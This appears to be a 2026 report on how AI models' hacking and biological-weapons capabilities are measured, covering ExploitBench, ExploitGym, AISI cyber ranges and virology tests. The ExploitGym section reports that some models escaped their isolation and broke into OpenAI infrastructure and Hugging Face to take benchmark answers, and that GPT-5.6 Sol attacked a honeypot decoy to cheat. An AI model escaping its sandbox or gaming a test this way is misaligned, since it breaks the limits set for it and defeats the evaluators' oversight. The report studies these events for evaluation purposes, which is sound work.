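After February 2026, Cybench could give no further warning about Anthropic's models. In April, the company decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public, largely because of what the model had done to real software. Mythos Preview scored the same on Cybench as Opus 4.6, which was already on general sale.

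## Exploit-writing benchmarks and tests rebuilt from newer software flaws

In September 2026, OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag challenges because its models had saturated them. It tested GPT-6 Astra, released that month, with benchmarks that mostly involve attacking real software. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists four public benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and two internal ones. Several measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, or exploit.

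### How ExploitBench grades an attack

Many benchmarks record only whether an attack succeeded, and they define success in different ways. CyberGym, which has 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects, mainly measures whether the model can make the faulty program crash. A crash proves the model reached the flaw, but most attackers want control of the machine, and a crash is only an early step towards that. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives credit for each step separately.

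The benchmark's targets are 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome and several other browsers. V8 has strong defenses, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw. The model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no example of an attack. Its position is much like that of an attacker who studies a security update and then attacks people who haven't installed it. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can find a flaw.

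Lee and Brumley divide the path to full control into 16 flags, grouped in five tiers. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each of three models reached each tier, counting the best of three attempts.

| Tier | Flags | What the model has to demonstrate | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Running the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | Triggering the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 |
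| 3 | 4 | Some control over memory inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 |
| 2 | 5 | Reaching memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | Taking over the program | 18 | 1 | 0 |

The sandbox is a barrier within the engine that limits the damage a flaw can do. Mythos Preview got past it on about half of the flaws and ran its own code on 18. None of the eight publicly available models ran its own code on any flaw in the main setup. Counting only whether a model could trigger the flaw would have put Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27 and hidden most of the difference in danger.

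Separate tiers also let evaluators compare models at the level where they still differ. *ExploitBench* found that several public models reached Tier 3 but rarely got further. A later paper that uses the benchmark, *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), therefore reports the share of runs that reach Tier 2 or higher.

A program checks every flag, so the result doesn't depend on the opinion of a person or another AI model. For most of the higher flags, the program creates random secrets that the model's code can read or change only if it has the ability the flag tests. The program runs this check three times, with new secrets each time, and gives credit only if all three succeed. Lee and Brumley also blocked two ways of cheating they had seen in early versions: reading the secrets from the disk and faking a crash.

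Every model worked under the same conditions, with a limit of 300 turns, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show each model's upper limit. When Lee and Brumley added occasional reminders during the run, the number of flaws that GPT-5.5 took to Tier 3 rose from 13 to 22. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the number fell from 16 to 8, while technical failures that ended runs early became about three times as common. GPT-5.5 also ran its own code on one flaw when it used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A developer relying on the main setup alone would have wrongly ruled out this ability in GPT-5.5.

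### GPT-6 Astra's perfect score

Lee and Brumley's paper is dated May 15, 2026. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 100%. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's scoring is generous. A model gets full marks for a flaw if it runs its own code in any of five attempts, and otherwise gets the share of the 16 flags it earned. Astra's score of 100% therefore means it ran its own code at least once on each of the 41 flaws, which it did even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% includes partial credit, so it could have fully exploited far fewer than 78.5% of the flaws.

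OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated these scores, because the flaws were old enough to have appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw OpenAI gave it, then recalled a different published flaw, from 2024, and used that one to run its own code. ExploitBench's top flag verifies that the model's code ran, but not which flaw it exploited.

The 100% score was a reasonable warning about computers without the latest updates, even if much of it came from memory, because criminals can still use a remembered exploit against someone running an old browser. But OpenAI's Critical level is about unpublished flaws, and remembering an old flaw is not evidence that a model can find or exploit those.

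### Twenty newer flaws

OpenAI then built a second test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. The test measures how often a model can run its own code by exploiting the specified flaw. OpenAI later ran it on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models.

| Model | ExploitBench | Newer flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 31.5% |
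| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 43.4% | 0% |

Two of the figures for the newer flaws are uncertain. Astra's 31.5% comes from an appendix that OpenAI added to the system card on September 22, but the launch post gives 39.0%, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in either place. OpenAI also calls GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% an artifact of the 300-turn limit. The model reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Depending on which figures are right, Astra succeeded about three to seven times as often as its predecessor.

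Part of the fall from 100% to 31.5% probably comes from the scoring rather than from memory. If OpenAI had counted how many of the 20 flaws a model exploited at least once, every score would be a multiple of 5%. Since 31.5% and 5.5% aren't, they are probably averages over repeated attempts, whereas the old test counted the best of five. A model that succeeds in 31.5% of its attempts on every flaw would exploit 85% of the flaws at least once in five attempts. If it always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others, five attempts would leave its score at 31.5%. The score comparable with Astra's 100% therefore lies between 31.5% and 85%.

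The new flaws may also be harder to exploit. OpenAI notes that some may not allow a model to run its own code under the test's conditions, so even a perfect attacker might not score 100%. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the image-recognition tests, they found that slightly harder images explained much of a similar drop in accuracy.

To isolate the effect of memory, OpenAI would need to compare older and newer flaws of equal difficulty, scored the same way. Human experts could attempt both sets to help estimate how much harder the new flaws are. Without such a comparison, the scores don't show how much of Astra's 100% came from memory.

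The results do show that Astra improved. Both models faced the same 20 flaws, so differences in difficulty or scoring cannot explain Astra's lead, although the turn limit may have exaggerated it. Astra also could not have memorized the flaws, because they became public after its knowledge cutoff. If its lead on the old test had come only from memory, it should have disappeared on the new one.

With only twenty flaws, either score could be about 30 points away from the model's rate on all flaws of this kind, by the bound given earlier. But two other tests that make memorization unlikely point in the same direction. OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges based on software similar to what the company uses, and all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. Astra succeeded on 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. In SRE-Bench, models are given 262 programs, written privately for the benchmark,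 and have to work out how they function without seeing the source code. Astra solved 88.0% on a single attempt, against 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With four attempts Astra solved 99.2%, so that version of the test was already saturated when OpenAI first reported it, even though it was designed to be free of contamination.

The most worrying result, which none of the percentages reflect, is that Astra found two previously unknown flaws while working on the newer ones and used them in its attacks. This is much closer to what OpenAI means by Critical than its behavior on the old test, where it switched to a memorized flaw.

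The low absolute score is also only limited reassurance, because an attacker needs just one working exploit. Astra could write some for flaws that had been public for at most about three months, in one of the best-defended programs in common use. But the same test was useful for assessing GPT-6 Sol, which scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench but no higher on the newer flaws. OpenAI concluded from its tests as a whole that GPT-6 Sol was below Critical.

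A test built from newer flaws becomes outdated once developers train models on text written after the flaws were disclosed. Like any rebuilt test, it also can't correct for a model's practice at the same kind of task. That limit matters more for models trained specifically to find and validate exploitable flaws, such as the one OpenAI introduced on November 5 in *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

### Irregular's three suites

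Irregular tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on three suites that differ in how much of the attacker's work the evaluator has already done. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

| Suite | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Challenges: network attack simulation | Average success | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | Average success | 85% | 100% |
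| Atomic Challenges: evasion | Average success | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | Average success | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | Challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The Atomic Challenges are short tasks with a clear scope. In two of the three areas, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored so high that Astra could improve only slightly. An evaluator who saw only those scores would have concluded that the two models were similar. On the multi-stage attacks of CyScenarioBench, Astra's average success rate was more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra completed 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

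The evasion tasks are an exception. Both models failed about half the time, so Astra had plenty of room to improve but did not. This is slightly reassuring, because an attacker that defenders notice early may achieve little.

FrontierCyber uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws and no prepared route to the goal. Depending on the challenge, the model may have to discover a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration. Irregular grouped the challenges by how hard it expected them to be. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges, 30% on the medium ones and 39% on the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at all three levels, which suggests that Irregular predicted poorly which challenges would be hard for that model.

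Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top group, Elite. These are probably harder for Astra than the hard ones, because otherwise it would have had only about a 3% chance of failing all seven. But seven failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve challenges of this kind, since they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 35%.

Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Yet in OpenAI's own tests, Astra broke into a hardened browser using flaws it had discovered. With up to 64 subagents, it took 29 hours to break into a version that lacked some of the usual protections, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The results may differ because the targets or the elicitation differed. Either way, a developer could not have relied on the failures in Irregular's tests to rule out attacks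 on well-defended systems.

### ExploitGym and the comparison with other developers

Researchers from UC Berkeley, the Max Planck Institute, UC Santa Barbara and Arizona State University designed ExploitGym, as Willison (2026) reports. The version OpenAI used has 869 known flaws: 502 in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and gets credit only if it develops this into an attack that runs code on another machine and retrieves a hidden string.

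An AI judge also confirms that the model used the intended flaw. This check should have caught Astra's switch to a remembered flaw on ExploitBench, but relying on a judge makes the score depend on the judge's accuracy, which is why Lee and Brumley prefer automatic checks.

In its launch post, OpenAI compares Astra with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 on only one hacking benchmark, ExploitGym. It reports scores of 42.4% for Astra, 30.4% for Mythos 5.1 and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI removed the six-hour limit for its own two models but says this made little difference because they work quickly. All three scores were far from the maximum, so in September 2026 the benchmark could still distinguish between leading models.

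In June, ExploitGym had shown a larger gap between models that scored almost the same on CyberGym. According to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, a secondary source, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% and GPT-5.5 about 26%. These models could routinely make a program crash but could not yet routinely write a full exploit.

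These June figures also show that a single score is weak evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored less than three points below Astra's later result, yet Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a specialized version for security work, so it may have scored higher because it had more training on such tasks or refused fewer of them. The scores may also not be fully comparable, because OpenAI tested Astra on an updated version of ExploitGym with stricter rules against cheating.

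The newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved a simulated company network that had no planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym on several models, including a highly capable one used only for internal research. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The models were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's incident report, they got around their isolation controls and broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure, then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

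OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the break-in to July 11 and reports that the models reached the database that held the benchmark's solutions. Willison recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that it was the source.

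An evaluator would have to discard the score of any run in which a model got the solutions, but would miss the test's most important finding by looking no further. The way the models got the solutions was much stronger evidence of hacking ability than a high score would have been, because nobody had planted a flaw for them, chosen Hugging Face as the target or given them a route to it.

The incident shows that the models could carry out such an attack at least once, under those conditions. It doesn't provide a success rate or a benchmark score that can be compared with other models' results. It is evidence about the models' behavior as well as their ability. OpenAI said the models were only trying to solve the evaluation problem. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The motive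 matters little for a capability assessment, because a criminal could ask for the same attack.

Astra was not involved in the incident, but OpenAI used it to design a new test for Astra. The company took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added a honeypot, a decoy target outside the assigned task that a model could attack instead. In the September 22 version, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, attacked the decoy in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%. It solved the assigned task honestly in 0.3% of cases. Astra never attacked the decoy and solved the assigned task honestly in 1.3%. OpenAI's earlier publications give somewhat lower attack and success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, 56% and 48%, and also report no cheating by Astra.

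If the decoy had contained the real answers and nobody had checked how the model got them, GPT-5.6 Sol could have scored more than 50% by cheating, even though it almost never solved the tasks.

The updated ExploitGym prevents models from installing software during a run and keeps the test environment offline. That should make its scores more trustworthy, but the models in July were supposed to be offline too. Evaluators can rely on isolation only while it is harder to break than the targets in the test. A model that scores high on an exploit-writing benchmark is more likely to be able to break it.

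## Simulated network attacks and real-world evidence of hacking ability

A cyber range requires an AI agent to carry out a whole intrusion, up to a goal such as taking over every machine on the network, rather than solve an isolated hacking puzzle. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a paper on AI hacking agents, cites evidence from the CAIBench benchmark that performance on isolated tasks does not reliably predict success in a complete attack.

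### How evaluators score a range

Evaluators count either the runs in which the agent reaches the final goal or the average number of steps it completes. These two scores can give very different impressions of progress. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the agent gets one try at each. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time finishes 3% of its runs, compared with 19% at a 95% success rate and 72% at 99%. The average number of steps completed rises more evenly, from 9 to 15 to 27. These figures are only illustrative because real agents can retry a failed step, but they show why an evaluator who counts only finished runs may get little warning before a model goes from usually failing to usually succeeding.

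OpenAI's scoring is more lenient. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the company counts each of its 15 ranges as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The pass rate dropped from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4 because the newer model passed one fewer range.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a small company's network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes.

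Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Most of that lead came from the three runs that Mythos Preview finished. Its other seven runs must have averaged about 18 steps, so in a typical run it got only slightly further than Opus 4.6.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, includes equipment for controlling industrial machinery. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office-computer sections and did not finish, so the failure was not evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer checkpoint of the same model had finished both ranges.

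According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had been using the newer checkpoint since April 7, so AISI's first results came from a weaker version than the one already in use. Anyone who had relied on those results to rule out an attack like Cooling Tower would have been wrong about the version the partners had.

| Range | Reported | Model | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
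| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | none |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

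In May, the best model still failed 4 of 10 runs of The Last Ones, so the range could still show further improvement. But its scores were imprecise, since two equally capable models could easily score 6 and 3 out of 10 by chance. On Cooling Tower, the number of finished runs did not distinguish between any models until May, because all of them had scored zero before then.

Both ranges simulated weakly defended networks and gave the attacker access from the start. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the tests did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI warned in April that ranges without defenses would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

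### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The corporate, management and research systems each have separately administered accounts and computers. The protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that looks for attacks on individual machines.

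AISI did not deliberately include a route to the goal. The model started on an attacker's machine with a network connection but no login for the company's systems. It had to obtain the research administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can often use in place of the password.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol without their hacking safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. GPT-6.2 Astra's results imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

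AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range separated the Astra models from their predecessor, but both Astra models saturated it the first time AISI used it, so only speed and cost still distinguished the two. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*.

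Because the range was new, tuning against it and leaked solutions are unlikely to explain the result, though training on similar attacks may have helped.

The range was easier to attack than a well-run network. It had no security staff and no automated system to respond to an intrusion. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation, even though the test's goal was to steal a login secret. The software updates dated from before September 2026. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

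The router mistake weakens the claim that the models beat the defenses as designed, but it gives less reason to dismiss the danger, because real networks contain mistakes too. In another project, AISI found that a leading model could turn a real misconfiguration into a five-step attack for less than £150 in tokens. The attack let an ordinary user reach other people's data. AISI's engineers could follow the attack path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

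Zero Energy also differs from most company networks in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. It is small, has no real users or old, forgotten systems, and does not use cloud services to manage logins. Success on it is strong evidence that the Astra models can break into some hardened networks without help, but does not show how often they would succeed against companies in general.

### RAND's study of people and AI agents

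AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, but the research institute RAND had studied that question with earlier models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which novices and more technical people, some with a background in security, attempted capture-the-flag challenges. They could use leading chatbots from August 2025 and had eight hours for the harder challenges. The chatbots produced no statistically significant uplift, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

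RAND's researchers later ran the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in less than an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process froze.

No novices took part in this second test, so the claim in the study's title is an inference. It is plausible because the researchers contributed so little, but a novice might not notice that a process had frozen. Between the two tests, the models improved, an agent replaced the chatbot, and researchers replaced the participants, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from each change. One model also built on progress another model had already made on a target, which would have made that challenge easier.

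Even so, the result shows how quickly reassuring evidence can become outdated. A developer could have cited the first experiment as evidence that AI gave novices little help with hacking, but by April 2026, publicly available tools could do the tasks those participants had failed.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that tests need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. AI may also help defenders, and a test that measures only attackers leaves out that help. The researchers acknowledge that tests with active defenders are expensive and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

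### Ranges with active defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested attacking AI agents on simulated networks with and without AI defenders. Without defenders, the attackers' success ranged from 41% to 100%, depending on the scenario. With defenders, it ranged from 0% to 55%. A high score on an undefended range can therefore greatly overstate what the same model would achieve against active defenders.

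In one scenario, a small defending model detected the attacker in about 20 minutes and a leading model took about two hours. Either would have been fast enough to interrupt a typical 15-hour attack on Zero Energy if it had worked equally well there. But the attackers in these experiments were weaker than Astra, and many companies have no defender of this kind. Agents can also adapt to automated protection. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of openly available ranges, some agents changed their attack code to get past a machine's defenses.

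### Flaws found in real software

A test's warning is more credible if it agrees with what the model does outside the test. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a program to find and fix flaws in important software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June.

Reviewers combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because early comparisons used nearly saturated tests and some used the weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

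The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 major organizations, the number of high or critical flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new types of flaw.

But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and a large search with an older model might also have found many of the flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a data-transfer program that people had already checked heavily, including with several AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than those earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a large advance in exploiting flaws but an uncertain one in finding them on a fixed budget.

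The counts of real flaws can't confirm the benchmark scores, because the counts measure a different skill and rise with spending as well as ability. In June, there was also no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code to compare the counts with.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

For months, defenders fixed record numbers of flaws without a matching rise in attacks. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable increase in attacks. On November 3, Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* reported that the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, but that experts still saw no corresponding rise in exploitation.

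Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. These frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run.

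The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC said the tools gave attackers no capabilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The attacks were easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This may explain how attacks could increase without a matching increase in the exploitation of newly found flaws.

Over the summer, several security evaluations went wrong when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that criminals will not do difficult work while they can still make easy money from old flaws. On this view, most real attacks are simpler than most capture-the-flag challenges.

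### Whether the scores predicted the attacks

The tests correctly showed that models' hacking ability was rising. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. In June, RAND researchers warned that unskilled people would be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they couldn't already. The NCSC's account of cheap attacks on familiar weaknesses fits that warning well.

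Attacks rose as the scores did, but this is a weak test of the scores because almost any increase in attacks, large or small, would have matched them. For a stronger test, evaluators would have needed to predict roughly when attacks would rise or by how much, and they could not do that from the scores.

AISI's tasks were also becoming too easy to measure the limits of the strongest models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate how long a task they could handle. AISI said the evidence did not show when models would reach a particular threshold or how they would perform against defended systems in the real world.

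The attacks also depended on factors such as whether criminals had convenient tools and whether companies had installed updates. Some of the models involved may have scored badly on the tests, as several open models had on Cybench in May. But newer open models may be much stronger, and the NCSC did not name the models attackers used, so nobody can match the attacks to a score. Even so, the threshold, which required a model to attack hardened systems without help, was clearly too high to provide warning of criminals using AI on poorly maintained ones.

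RAND's inexpensive test was more informative about that threat than a harder range would have been, because it showed how little skill and money an attacker needed. Zero Energy is better evidence about the rarer attacker who wants to get into a well-protected network. The NCSC's November account included no such attacks, but that is little reassurance, because developers restrict access to their strongest hacking models and the Astra models that solved the range had their safeguards off.

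## Biological and chemical weapons tests

Evaluators measure skills that a maker of biological weapons would need, because they cannot let a model help make a weapon to see whether it works. They can test hacking more directly, by letting a model attack a simulated company network. Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment, practical laboratory skill and persistence after failures, but most of the tests measure only whether a model can answer questions about the science. A low score can therefore support the conclusion that a model is not dangerous in this area, but a high score is only weak evidence that it is.

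### The public question sets

In June 2025, Epoch AI reviewed how eight developers tested for biological risks. The review, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Meta had also published some results. Ho and Berg found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any such tests.

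Developers most often used three public tests: WMDP, LAB-Bench and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). WMDP consists of textbook-style questions on hazardous knowledge. LAB-Bench covers general laboratory research, and its ProtocolQA section requires the model to find errors that the test's designers inserted into published protocols. Ho and Berg doubted that the inserted errors resemble real mistakes, and pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

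Most public question sets in biology stayed difficult for AI models for about two years. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on them. By mid-2025, models scored clearly above the experts and close to the maximum. Of the three common tests, only the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was not yet largely saturated.

Developers' private tests might have filled the gap, but outsiders could rarely interpret them. In one trial with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set its threshold for significant added risk at five times the score that people achieved with the internet alone. Those people scored 25%, which would put the threshold at 125%. Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether such a score was possible, because Anthropic had not published the scoring range.

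They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards to Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

### Why the Virology Capabilities Test lasted longer

The VCT measures whether someone can work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment, often from a photograph. SecureBio wrote the questions so that nobody could find the answers online, and many depend on tacit knowledge. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties.

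The scoring also makes the test hard. Each question in this format has 4 to 10 statements, and the answer must identify all the correct ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time would get about 22% of the questions right, if the judgments are independent. At 90% per statement, the score would be about 59%. A model that scores more than twice as high as the experts may therefore be only moderately more reliable on each statement. Still, a single bad decision can make an experiment fail, so all-or-nothing scoring is defensible.

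In 2025, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) could still show which of two models knew more virology. But models had already scored above the experts' average, which Anthropic uses as its threshold, so the test could no longer support a conclusion that a model lacked dangerous capabilities.

The table shows how three of Anthropic's models did on the VCT and on two longer virology tasks, according to the company's system cards for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1.

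| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 0.221 | 0.483 | 0.574 | 0.58 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The VCT no longer separates Anthropic's strongest models either. On the company's original version of the test, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 5 scored 0.59. After Anthropic updated that version to suit newer models, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. The software change reversed their order, so a difference of a few points means little. SecureBio's figure for an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, about 61%, is close to these scores. The remaining questions may be too hard for current models, or some may have disputable answers, and the scores alone can't show which.

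*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide information about models, but a set of difficult tasks still does. The paper used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. It also found that recent gains were concentrated in hard tasks that may matter for real-world risk. An average over all the tasks would partly hide those gains.

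### How Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has a threshold for new weapons in addition to the one for help with known weapons described earlier. The company rewrote it in 2026, and it now covers models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop such a weapon. Anthropic already treated its recent models as having reached the known-weapons threshold, so a high score on the tests for that threshold could not trigger new safeguards. The open question was whether Mythos 5.1 had reached the threshold for new weapons.

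The long virology tasks are among the tests for known weapons. Anthropic developed them with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science to measure whether a model can plan the complex process of acquiring a pathogen from start to finish. Mythos 5.1 passed the 0.80 mark on both tasks, by one point on the first. Opus 4.6 had missed the same mark by one point in February. Slightly better prompts might have reversed that result, so it would have been weak grounds for ruling out danger.

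Mythos 5.1 also did worse on the second task than the two older models, but that doesn't necessarily mean it has less knowledge. Anthropic reported the best score from several versions of Mythos Preview. Also, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, which supplied several of the scores on tests for known weapons, still occasionally refused or underperformed on dual-use biology tasks.

#### The DNA-screening test

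Anthropic plans to drop the test of whether a model can get dangerous DNA past manufacturers' screening. Mythos 5.1's designs met all five of the grader's criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and even the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern requires all ten. But Anthropic is increasingly concerned that the scores are not meaningful evidence of whether the designs are biologically viable. Some designs that would work may fail the automatic checks, and some that pass would not produce a functioning virus.

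The definitions of the levels of concern had also changed. In April, a model reached the higher level if it evaded every screening method for at least one pathogen. By September, it had to meet every criterion for all ten pathogens with every method. Mythos 5.1's single success might have reached the higher level under the April definition.

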